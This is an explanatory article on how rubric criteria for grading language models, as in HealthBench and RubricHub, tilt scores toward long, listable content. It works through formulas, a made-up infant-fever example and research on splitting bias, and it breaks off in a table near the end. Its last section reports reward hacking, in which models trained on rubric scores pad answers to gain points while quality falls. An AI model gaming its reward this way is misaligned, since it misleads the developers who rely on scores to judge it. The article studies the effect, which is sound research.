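# How the number and fineness of rubric criteria tilt scores toward listable content

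## How a checklist written for one prompt becomes a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a person or a program writes for a single prompt and then uses to grade answers to it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use rubrics to test and train their models. The grade is usually a weighted sum, which is the total points for the criteria an answer meets. Most criteria are content criteria, which ask whether a particular fact, topic or warning appears in the answer. Fewer are quality criteria, which ask how well judged the answer is, for instance whether it puts the important thing first. An answer that mentions a great deal can therefore outscore one that gives better advice. Researchers disagree about how large this tilt is and what causes it. Some attribute it to criteria missing from the rubric, some to adding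 up the points, and others to how many points each criterion is worth.

### Why graders turned to rubrics

Reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries out answers and a score steers it toward the better ones) has advanced quickly on tasks where a program can check the output, such as by running code against test cases or comparing a number with the right one. Open-ended tasks, such as replying to a worried patient, have no answer key. Older automatic metrics compared an output with a reference answer, often by counting shared words. Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these metrics tracked human preferences poorly, since there are many ways to answer an open question well. Researchers then began asking a second language model, the judge, to rate answers directly. Judges scale well but have known biases, such as a tendency to score longer answers higher. Rubrics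 grew out of attempts to make judges more reliable, as people wrote increasingly detailed instructions that turned into checklists.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for training on rubrics partly because the common alternative, a reward model, tends to favor surface features such as length and formatting. A reward model learns to score answers from many human choices between pairs, while a rubric at least states what earns credit. In their experiments, training with rubrics beat training on a judge's unaided 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so part of the larger gain may come from training and test sharing a format.

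Gunjal and colleagues also built about 3,000 pairs, each with an approved medical answer and a deliberately spoiled version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric. This is good evidence that rubrics help a judge notice errors and omissions. It is weaker evidence that they help with answers that are complete but show poor judgment, because the suggested ways of spoiling an answer tended to remove or falsify content, which a checklist is well suited to catch.

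### Who writes the criteria, and how many

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, and AI companies now cite it in the technical reports that accompany new models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, language models generated most of the conversations, and physicians then wrote a rubric of criteria for each one. The 262 physicians wrote 48,562 unique criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, gives two examples. One criterion awards seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

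The median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark with exactly 30 criteria per case. Dividing HealthBench's 48,562 unique criteria by its 5,000 conversations gives just under ten, but some criteria recur across conversations. Among the 3,474 HealthBench questions on which Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's summaries, rubrics ran from 2 to 48 criteria with a median of 12, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the aspect of the answer it covers. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, puts completeness at 39% of criteria, accuracy at 33%, awareness of context at 16%, communication at 8% and instruction following at 4%.

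Physicians are expensive, so the large training collections rely on language models to write the criteria. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Several models draft criteria with reference to a sample answer, and the drafts are then merged. A model then examines two strong answers and adds harder criteria meant to tell them apart. The writing and medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt, although the drafting instructions request 3 to 25. One published example concerns a patient whose foot turns red when it touches the floor after ankle surgery. Its rubric gives ten points for explaining that gravity and changed circulation are the likely cause, eight for connecting the colour to the surgery and the cast, five for saying that physical therapy should help,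 and so on for more than a dozen criteria.

The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* are much shorter. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models write them from reference answers for roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and got 7.5 on average. Each criterion has one of four labels, to which the researchers assigned weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall.

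### From verdicts to a number

For each criterion, HealthBench's judge receives the conversation, the answer and that criterion alone, and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the benchmark's mental-health conversations, reprints the judge's instructions, and RubricHub uses the same wording. An answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it doesn't have to include the listed examples. If a criterion asks for side effects "such as" nausea and constipation, an answer that mentions only cramps still passes. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the fault is present, so a concise answer gets "false" on "Is overly verbose" and loses no points.

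This kind of verdict is all or nothing. If a criterion only requires the answer to state that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, the answer gets all seven points whether the statement appears in the opening line or the fourteenth paragraph. Order, emphasis and concision affect the score only if a criterion covers them.

Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, on a random sample of 3,000 cases that physicians had also graded. It agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). Flathers and colleagues had three judges from different companies grade identical answers from 20 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically but differed in strictness, with the most lenient scoring about 0.08 above the overall mean of 0.52 and the strictest about 0.05 below it. Verdicts on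 single criteria are thus fairly dependable, at least by the standard of physicians' own disagreements, but this doesn't establish that their sum measures the right thing.

The sum itself is simple. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out HealthBench's version, in which *w* stands for the points of a criterion and *z* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not:

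$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, penalties included, divided by the total positive points, which is the most it could earn. Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. Four positive criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, and two negative ones deduct 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. An answer that meets all four positive criteria and commits neither fault scores 22/22. If it also invented clinical information, it would score 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that only referred her to her doctor for dosing and invented clinical information would score −4/22. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations, counting each equally however long its rubric, and clips the average to between 0 and 1.

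The training collections treat faults differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit for avoiding them, and divide the points earned by the sum of all the weights. Li and colleagues dropped negative criteria. One of their models scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained on positive criteria alone and 63.2 when penalties were included, and they attribute the gap to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Without negative criteria, an extra sentence can lower the rubric score only if it makes the answer fail a criterion it would otherwise have met. Li and colleagues discouraged overly long answers with a length penalty in the reward, separate from the rubric.

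### A two-month-old with a fever

In a made-up example, a parent writes that their two-month-old has a fever and asks what to do. A fever at that age needs urgent medical assessment because a serious infection may show few other signs. The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Kind | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical care | Content | Met | Met |
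| States that 38 °C (100.4 °F) or above counts as a fever | Content | Met | Met |
| Advises against giving fever medicine before a clinician has agreed to it | Content | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | Content | – | Met |
| Lists warning signs such as poor feeding or unusual sleepiness | Content | – | Met |
| Names common causes of fever in infants | Content | – | Met |
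| Mentions continuing to offer feeds | Content | – | Met |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | Content | – | Met |
| Puts urgent care first | Quality | Met | – |
| Is short enough to act on | Quality | Met | – |
| **Score** | | **5/10** | **8/10** |

Answer A is three sentences long and opens by telling the parent to have the baby seen now. Answer B is a page and a half long and accurate throughout, but it gives that instruction only near the end. A is more useful to a parent reading at two in the morning, yet B wins by three points. Every verdict in the table is correct, so even a perfect judge would score B higher.

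The example gives every criterion equal points to keep the sums easy. Someone writing a real rubric could give ten points for putting urgent care first and one for describing hospital tests, but the number of criteria on each subject would still affect that subject's weight in the score. The example is also deliberately lopsided, so it doesn't show how often real rubrics rank two answers this way.

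### One verdict per criterion, or one score for the whole list

Everything so far assumes that the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. Gunjal and colleagues call this "explicit aggregation", and HealthBench and RubricHub both work this way. In whole-list scoring, which they call "implicit aggregation", the judge receives the answer and the complete rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically", and the rating doesn't have to equal a sum. Given the fever rubric, such a judge could rate A above B because urgent care matters most. It could also check the criteria one by one and arrive at much the same ranking as the formula, and we couldn't tell from the rating alone which it had done.

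Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results from whole-list scoring. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and leave the choice to the practitioner. Their whole-list judge saw all the criteria together and was not bound by the hand-set weights, so the comparison does not show whether summing or the particular weights caused the weaker results. Whole-list scoring also differs from a rubric-free comparison, in which a judge chooses between two answers without seeing any criteria.

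### How training uses the score

A tilted score misranks some answers in a test, and a model trained on that score adjusts to it. *Rubrics as Rewards* and RubricHub use forms of group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 8 in RubricHub). The judge scores each answer against the rubric, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. It then changes the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, and repeats the process over thousands of prompts. If the fever prompt produced only A and B, the average would be 0.65. B would score 0.15 above it and A 0.15 below, so the update would push the model toward long answers that bury the urgent advice.

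Developers can also use rubric scores to choose answers for a model to imitate in ordinary training. Before the reinforcement stage, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each of a set of prompts, kept the highest-scoring answer to each if it scored above 0.6, and trained their model to reproduce the answers they kept. On the fever prompt, this procedure would keep B and discard A.

Group-relative training depends on score differences between answers to the same prompt. If all 8 or 16 answers earn the same score, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This gives developers a practical reason to want long, demanding rubrics, which separate answers that a coarse list would score alike. Li and colleagues designed RubricHub to make such distinctions, and report as a strength that even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 on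 its rubrics.

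## How the number and fineness of criteria set their weight

A quality dimension is a group of criteria about one aspect of an answer, such as completeness or communication. Its effective weight is the combined points of its criteria divided by the points in the whole rubric. A rubric's writer sets the points for each criterion, but nobody has to decide the effective weight of each dimension, which depends partly on how many criteria the writer produces for it.

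### From points to shares

Suppose for now that all points are positive. Let $W_d$ be the combined points of the criteria in dimension $d$, and $W$ the combined points of the whole rubric. Let $S_d$ be the dimension score, meaning the fraction of $W_d$ that an answer earns. An answer then earns $W_d S_d$ points in each dimension, so

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j z_j=\frac{1}{W}\sum_d W_d S_d=\sum_d \frac{W_d}{W}\,S_d .$$

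The weighted sum is therefore an average of the dimension scores, each weighted by $W_d/W$, its effective weight. Since $W_d$ is the number of criteria in the dimension times their average points, doubling the number of criteria has the same effect as doubling the points of each.

In the fever rubric, content has an effective weight of 0.8 and quality 0.2. Answer A therefore scores 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50, and answer B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. On HealthBench, 39% of criteria assess completeness and 8% assess communication, so the average communication criterion would need almost five times the points of the average completeness criterion for the two dimensions to have equal weight.

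Calculating the weight of penalties requires a small adjustment, because they can lower a score without counting toward the points available. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat all points as positive and divide each criterion's points by the total to get its share of "scoring mass". In the insulin example, the positive criteria total 22 points and the penalties 10, so the eight-point penalty for invented clinical information accounts for 8/32, or a quarter, of the range between the worst and best possible scores.

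Carefully chosen points could offset lopsided counts of criteria, but the points rubric writers assign are not always a good guide to importance. Aich and colleagues compared the points in 48 expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by a panel of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48, the criteria with more points tended to be rated less essential by the panel. In those rubrics, the experts' points conflict with a model's votes, and either could be wrong about importance.

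### What dividing by the total does

In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) break a reference answer into scoring points worth 1, 2 or 3 marks, and divide the marks an answer earns by the total available. They say this makes prompts with different numbers of scoring points comparable. The scores are comparable in one respect, because a perfect answer gets 1 whether there are five scoring points or fifty.

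The division doesn't change the balance between dimensions. Content and quality share the same denominator, so their ratio stays at 8 to 2. Two answers to the same prompt also share that denominator, so the division cannot change which one scores higher.

The same criteria can carry different weights on different prompts, even when every score runs from 0 to 1. If a second rubric had 28 content criteria and the same two quality criteria, quality would control under 7% of the score instead of 20%. In Yu and colleagues' method, the number of scoring points depends on how densely the reference answer packs its information. If a grader added two fixed criteria about emphasis and brevity to each list, those criteria would count least on the prompts with the most facts to mention, which are often the ones where selecting and ordering the facts matters most.

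When all criteria carry equal points, each one counts for less as the list grows. An answer that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others scores 90% on a list of ten and about 97% on a list of thirty.

### When the longer answer wins

The fever example generalises easily. Let a rubric have $F$ content criteria and $Q$ quality criteria worth one point each. Answer A meets a fraction $a$ of the content and all the quality criteria, while answer B meets all the content and no quality criteria. A earns $aF + Q$ points and B earns $F$, so B wins when

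$$F(1-a) > Q .$$

The left side is the number of content criteria that A misses, and the right side is the number of quality criteria that B fails. With $F = 8$, $a = 3/8$ and $Q = 2$, A misses five content criteria and B fails two quality criteria, so B scores higher.

Suppose A always covers the same three essentials, while the rubric writer keeps adding criteria for other things an answer might mention. With five content criteria, A and B tie. With six, B wins, and each later addition widens the gap in points. Emphasis and brevity then count for a smaller share of the score, though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reduce their weight.

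If criteria have different points, the same condition applies to point totals instead of counts, so B wins when A misses more points on content than B misses on quality. That result can be fair. If A had left out the advice against giving medicine before speaking to a clinician, and the rubric gave that advice many points, B might deserve to win. Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on how much the omitted items matter to the person asking.

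### Splitting and merging

Granularity is how finely a requirement is divided into separate criteria. Splitting replaces one criterion with several that cover its parts, and merging does the opposite. If a writer splits a criterion worth $w$ points into $k$ criteria worth $w$ points each, the requirement's total grows from $w$ to $kw$, and every other requirement's share of the score shrinks. If the writer instead divides the original $w$ points among the parts, the effective weights do not change.

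The table applies several such changes to the fever rubric. The version with split warning signs has separate criteria for poor feeding, unusual sleepiness and fast breathing, and B mentions all three. The merged versions put the same eight content items into two criteria worth one point each.

| Version of the fever rubric | Quality's effective weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ten criteria, one point each | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
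| Warning signs split into three, one point each | 17% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Original, with each quality criterion raised to four points | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Content merged into two groups of four, partial credit | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Content merged into the same two groups, all or nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Content merged into three essentials and five extras, all or nothing | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

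Under merging with partial credit, A earns 3/8 of the two content points and both quality points, so it scores (0.75 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.69. Raising the quality criteria to four points each gives the same scores. The dimension scores are the same in both versions, so the totals depend only on the effective weights, not on whether those weights came from the number of criteria or from the points.

Merging requires a judgment about which items belong together, and the last two rows show that this judgment can decide the winner when verdicts are all-or-nothing. A covers only part of each group of four, so under HealthBench's true-or-false verdicts it gets no credit for either, and the two answers tie. If the writer instead puts the three essentials in one group and the extras in the other, A gets full credit for the essentials and wins comfortably.

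Splitting a criterion can also tilt a score when the total points stay fixed. Under HealthBench's "such as" rule, an answer that names one suitable warning sign satisfies the unsplit criterion. If the writer divides that criterion's single point equally among three named signs, the same answer gets a third of a point. Full credit now requires all three signs, which favours exhaustive answers even though the subject's effective weight hasn't changed. By contrast, splitting a criterion whose parts are joined by "and" gives partial credit to an answer that meets only some of the parts and would previously have received none.

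### How people weight divided objectives

Decision analysts have studied a related effect in people since the 1980s. Their methods help someone choose between options, such as traffic plans for a city, by scoring each option on several attributes and adding up the scores times their weights. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, writes the value of an option $x$ as

$$v(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i),$$

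where $v_i(x_i)$ is the option's score on attribute $i$. This is a rubric's weighted sum with graded scores in place of yes or no. Broader objectives sit above the attributes, as "environment" sits above pollution and urban scenery, and an objective's weight is by definition the sum of the weights below it. Decision analysts would thus recognise effective weight. They also hold that an objective should keep the same weight however finely someone lists its parts.

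In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked participants to weight the attributes under three objectives, which were spelled out as three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This effect, now known as splitting bias, appeared with several ways of asking for weights, and was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from participants' overall judgments of options. They attributed the bias to salience, since spelling something out makes it easier to keep in mind.

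Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994) also observed the bias when people weighted considerations in choosing a school. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed the field in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* and found five experiments devoted to the bias, all of which reported it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried to prevent it with instruction and training in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Most university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents still showed it, and the total weight they gave grew in proportion to the number of parts.

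In Pöyhönen's thesis, two undivided objectives each received about half the weight on average. When participants instead weighted six attributes, four belonging to one objective and two to the other, the objective with four received an average of 0.64. This is close to the 0.67 it would have received if all six attributes had been weighted equally. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain such results by supposing that people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a similar bias when people judge probabilities. Their estimates shift toward equal probabilities for the events the analyst lists, so they depend on how many events are listed.

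However, averages can mislead here because, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, averaging over a large group tends to produce even weights whatever the individuals think. One participant included in the averages above gave the larger objective nearly the same weight both times, 0.77 and 0.79. In a further experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (1997, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*) found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. They suggest that people's numbers mostly express a ranking and that forcing the weights to add up to one then distorts them, so individuals do show biases, but not always the same one.

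Splitting bias is an inconsistency in judgment, in which a person considers an objective more important because its parts are listed. In a rubric, splitting a criterion can increase its weight even when the writer's judgment is consistent, because the points are added together. If a writer believes that warning signs deserve one point but splits them into three criteria worth one point each, their weight triples. The effect has an exact size and always increases the weight. Dividing the original point among the three criteria would remove it, but training the writer to judge importance more consistently would not.

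The two effects could also compound. A physician who assigns points to a dozen criteria one at a time is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, who weighted a flat list of attributes. If the physician also gives middling points to nearly everything, the number of criteria in each category will largely determine that category's share of the points. This is a plausible extension of the findings, although the participants were weighting objectives for decisions, not writing rubrics.

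### The case for fine criteria

If adding criteria only distorted weights, the obvious advice would be to write fewer and broader ones. There are good reasons not to.

A compound criterion is harder to judge. Suppose one criterion requires an answer to recommend urgent care, define a fever, explain how to measure it and advise against giving medicine first. The judge has to check that all four statements are present and adequate, then give one verdict. If it reads each part correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognise a fully adequate answer only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the four parts are separate criteria, the same answer earns 95% of the points on average. The single verdict also gives an answer with three of the four statements the same zero as an answer with none, and a developer can't see from it which part was missing.

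Aich and colleagues list non-atomic criteria, which bundle several requirements, as a fault that makes grading less reliable. They treat redundant criteria as a separate fault that affects whether the rubric measures the right content. When they deliberately merged criteria in 60 expert-written rubrics, the remaining criteria looked considerably more relevant to the task. They observe that if a rubric is judged by the average relevance of its criteria, merging alone can improve its score, so a short list of criteria that sound important is not necessarily a better rubric.

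Many small verdicts also carry more information than a few large ones. Yu and colleagues compared their weighted scoring points with broad three-level and five-level ratings on ten long-answer tasks. The scoring points matched a reference ranking of answers better than both ratings did on nine of the ten. On finance questions, their rank correlation with the reference was 0.55, against 0.34 for the three-level rating and 0.28 for the five-level one. When they reduced every scale to yes or no, the three-level rating's correlation on those questions fell to 0.09, while the scoring points' correlation fell only to 0.48. A long list of criteria is therefore one way to capture degrees of quality when each verdict has to be yes or no.

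The scoring points differed from the five-level rating in fineness, but they also had reference context that the rating lacked. A checklist written from the question alone did poorly on many of the tasks despite being fairly detailed. GPT-4o also supplied the reference ranking, so the correlations measure agreement with another model and would not reveal a preference for exhaustive answers that the two methods shared.

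### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, offer the most developed argument for splitting broad criteria into finer ones. In their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a language model reads eight sample answers to a prompt and drafts criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, it is considered too broad to tell good answers apart, and the model writes finer criteria on the same subject. For example, "Gives advice about the fever" might become criteria about when to seek care, what to avoid and what to watch for.

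One filter then discards any criterion that favours a weak model's output over a strong model's, and another discards criteria that overlap substantially with the rest. The process repeats until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and most of the growth came within three rounds.

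Shen and colleagues tested the result by having a judge choose between the two answers in each pair. The rubric-based judges chose the answer with the higher total. The JudgeBench set used here has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. PPE, a second benchmark, contains about 10,200 pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. Every criterion in the decomposed rubrics below has the same weight.

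| What the judge used | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Decomposed and filtered rubric, uniform weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |

Splitting accounts for little of the jump from 42.9% to 70.0% on JudgeBench. Most of the gain came from letting the rubric's writer see sample answers, which alone raised accuracy to 66.8%. Splitting and filtering together added the other 3.2 percentage points, or about 11 of the 350 pairs. The PPE evidence is stronger because the gain was 6.5 points on a much larger set, and it turned a rubric that did worse than no rubric into one that did better. With Llama 3.1-405B in place of GPT-4o, the same step added 5.1 points on JudgeBench and 2.3 on PPE. The finer rubrics did better in all four comparisons, but none of these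 separates the effect of splitting from that of filtering.

The improvement also carried over to training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 81.3 on a general benchmark after training on decomposed rubrics with uniform weights, compared with 79.2 after training on the undivided rubrics. That benchmark also uses criteria written for each prompt, so it may reward some of the same qualities as the rubrics.

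Shen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such gains. Suppose there are $m$ criteria with equal weights. Each has an edge $\mu$, meaning that on average its verdict leans toward the better answer, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Any two criteria's noise has correlation $\rho$. The chance that the total picks the worse answer is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

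The second fraction works like a count of independent criteria. If $\rho$ is zero, the fraction equals $m$, so going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the exponent and greatly reduces the bound on error. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the same increase only raises the fraction from 2.5 to 3.0, and adding more criteria cannot raise it above 3.3. Shen and colleagues also propose weights that discount correlated criteria, and these weights raised accuracy further.

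This argument answers the worry about listable content only if its assumptions hold. A criterion such as "describes the tests a hospital may run" may well have a positive edge on average, since better answers often contain more useful information. But it favours the worse answer whenever the better one leaves such things out. On the fever prompt, five content criteria all favour B because it mentions everything. Their errors are strongly correlated, so they don't cancel out as independent errors would, and a sixth criterion of this kind would add to the same mistake. The mathematics supports adding criteria that bring fresh evidence about which answer is better much more than it supports dividing a list of facts ever more finely.

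The experiments show signs of this limit. When Shen and colleagues let the process continue until it had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy on JudgeBench with uniform weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, slightly below that of the undivided rubrics. They attribute such drops partly to noise from correlated criteria, though a difference of about 13 pairs could also be partly due to chance. The choice of sample answers mattered much more. Decomposed rubrics reached 70.0% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 57.4% when they all came from GPT-4o, which suggests that what the criteria covered affected accuracy more than how finely they were divided.

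Shen and colleagues warn of "over-decomposition", in which the method breaks criteria into fragments that match stylistic quirks of the eight sample answers. They also warn that the first filter can go wrong where people prefer brevity or caution. If the stronger model usually writes more, a criterion that rewards short answers will tend to favor the weaker model, and the filter may discard it as mistaken. The finished rubric could then have finer criteria for content and none for length.

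### Testing whether a split is useful

Splitting a criterion at uniform weights gives the judge finer questions but also gives the subject more of the score, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison can't show whether the split helped. A controlled test would separate the two effects by grading the same pairs of answers with four versions of a rubric. The versions would cover the warning signs with one criterion worth one point, one worth three points, three worth a third of a point each, and three worth one point each.

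If the three small criteria beat the single one-point criterion, the finer questions themselves help, because the subject has the same weight in both. If the single three-point criterion does just as well as three one-point criteria, the apparent benefit of splitting came only from the added weight, and the writer could have gotten it by giving the original criterion more points. The comparison between undivided and decomposed rubrics in Shen and colleagues' table changes the fineness, weights and selection of criteria together, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

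The test needs a standard from outside the rubric, such as experts choosing between answers without seeing any criteria. It also needs enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Otherwise, a split that merely rewards longer lists could pass, because the longer answer would usually be the better one.

A check that takes less work uses only the pairs on which the original criterion gives both answers the same verdict, so any success in separating them must come from the finer criteria. If the finer criteria favour the better answer clearly more often than the worse one, the split has added information. If they nearly always agree with one another and favour the better answer no more often than chance, the split has only added weight. The check should use new answers rather than the samples that prompted the split, because a criterion fitted to a quirk of eight answers will seem to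 distinguish those eight.

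## Why rubrics list content more than quality, and what training on them does

The fever rubric is made up, but real rubrics lean the same way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens and examine what it does to a model in training. "Reward hacking" means that a model raises the score it trains on while moving away from what the score was supposed to measure. The work comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and three of its six authors also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The argument has four steps:

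1. A rubric writer can list in advance what a good answer should contain, but cannot list all the ways an answer can turn out bloated, tangential or subtly false.
2. Rubrics therefore consist mostly of presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something. They have few absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something or by proving true when checked.
3. A model trained on the weighted sum learns to add material, because additions earn points and few criteria penalise them.
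4. The added material eventually makes answers worse, so the score rises while quality falls.

These steps need separate tests. Rubrics could lean toward content for other reasons, and longer answers aren't always worse.

### Listing facts and listing failures

In a few minutes, a paediatrician could list most of what a good answer to the fever question should contain, but the list of possible failures is open-ended. An answer might give a dose meant for older children, cite a guideline that doesn't exist, reassure the parent in one paragraph and alarm them in the next, or spend half a page on teething. Each could become a criterion, but only if the rubric's writer thinks of it first.

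Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on full rubrics and another on rubrics without the pitfall criteria, and both scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. They suggest this is because a useful pitfall criterion has to anticipate the mistakes the model will make, which often takes human expertise. The scores may also have tied because HealthBench mostly tests content, so it might not measure much of what good pitfall criteria would improve.

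Rubric writers don't have to list every failure, because one broad criterion can cover many. "Contains no medically incorrect statements" covers any number of errors, and "Is overly verbose" covers any kind of padding. But broad criteria shift the difficulty to the judge, who must verify every claim to confirm that an answer contains no errors, whereas finding one statement is enough to confirm that it mentions feeding. A broad criterion also counts only once. If a rubric has thirty facts and one accuracy criterion, all worth one point, accuracy controls about 3% of the score, and an answer with nine false claims loses no more than an answer with one. The first step of the argument is therefore better understood as a claim about effective weight. Each fact tends to get its own criterion, while all possible falsehoods share one or two.

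Broad criteria can't simply replace prompt-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical helpfulness. Conciseness made up a quarter of the score, far more than in most prompt-specific rubrics. The model did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what each question requires. The result doesn't rule out combining the two kinds of criteria.

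Rubric writers can also study model failures before they write criteria. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the rubric writers first read several model answers to each prompt and restated what the user wanted. This helps with the mistakes models make today, but less with mistakes that appear only during training, after the model has adapted to the rubric.

### Instructions to rubric writers

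The instructions that rubric writers follow add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for rubric writers defines four categories for its 7 to 20 criteria. For each category, the table shows the points specified in the prompt, the weights the researchers used instead when they scored criteria separately in training, and the share of criteria in their medical collection.

| Category | Points in the prompt | Weight in training | Share of medical criteria |
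|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: critical facts and safety checks | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important: key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3–4 | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional: helpful style or extra depth | 1–2 | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall: common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% |

Conciseness is an optional criterion, included only "if brevity is valued" for the question. One essential fact therefore counts two and a half to five times as much as conciseness under the prompt's points, and a little over three times as much under the training weights. By contrast, the prompt for medical questions suggests a criterion in the important category, worth three or four points, for explaining the reasoning before the final answer where that order is appropriate.

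Many of the pitfalls are effectively content criteria. The medical prompt requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In a published example about treating a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the pitfall deducts a point if the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, so an answer can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence about them. Pitfalls were phrased positively in training, which turns this one into a requirement to mention those risks. The 13.1% share for pitfalls therefore overstates how much of the collection discourages anything.

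A rubric can reward much more content than the reference answer it was based on contains. In one published science example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the response should include an explanation with examples. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol dissolves it better. Under the rubric's seven criteria, that answer would earn 5 out of 24 points. Most of the shortfall is fair, since the reference answer gives no explanation. But the rubric also awards two points for additional examples or further detail, and it has no criterion for conciseness, for which the rubric-writing prompt allows at most two points.

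These instructions make a tilt toward listable content likely, but Gunjal and colleagues' experiments don't show that the points did much harm. Removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and Gunjal and colleagues describe the effect of the weights as minimal. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped, at least on a test that also rewards coverage.

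### What 12,956 criteria reward

To measure the imbalance, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in RubricHub's rubrics for 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. They did the same for HealthBench.

| What the criterion checks | Share of points, RubricHub | Share of points, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Names particular items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
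| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
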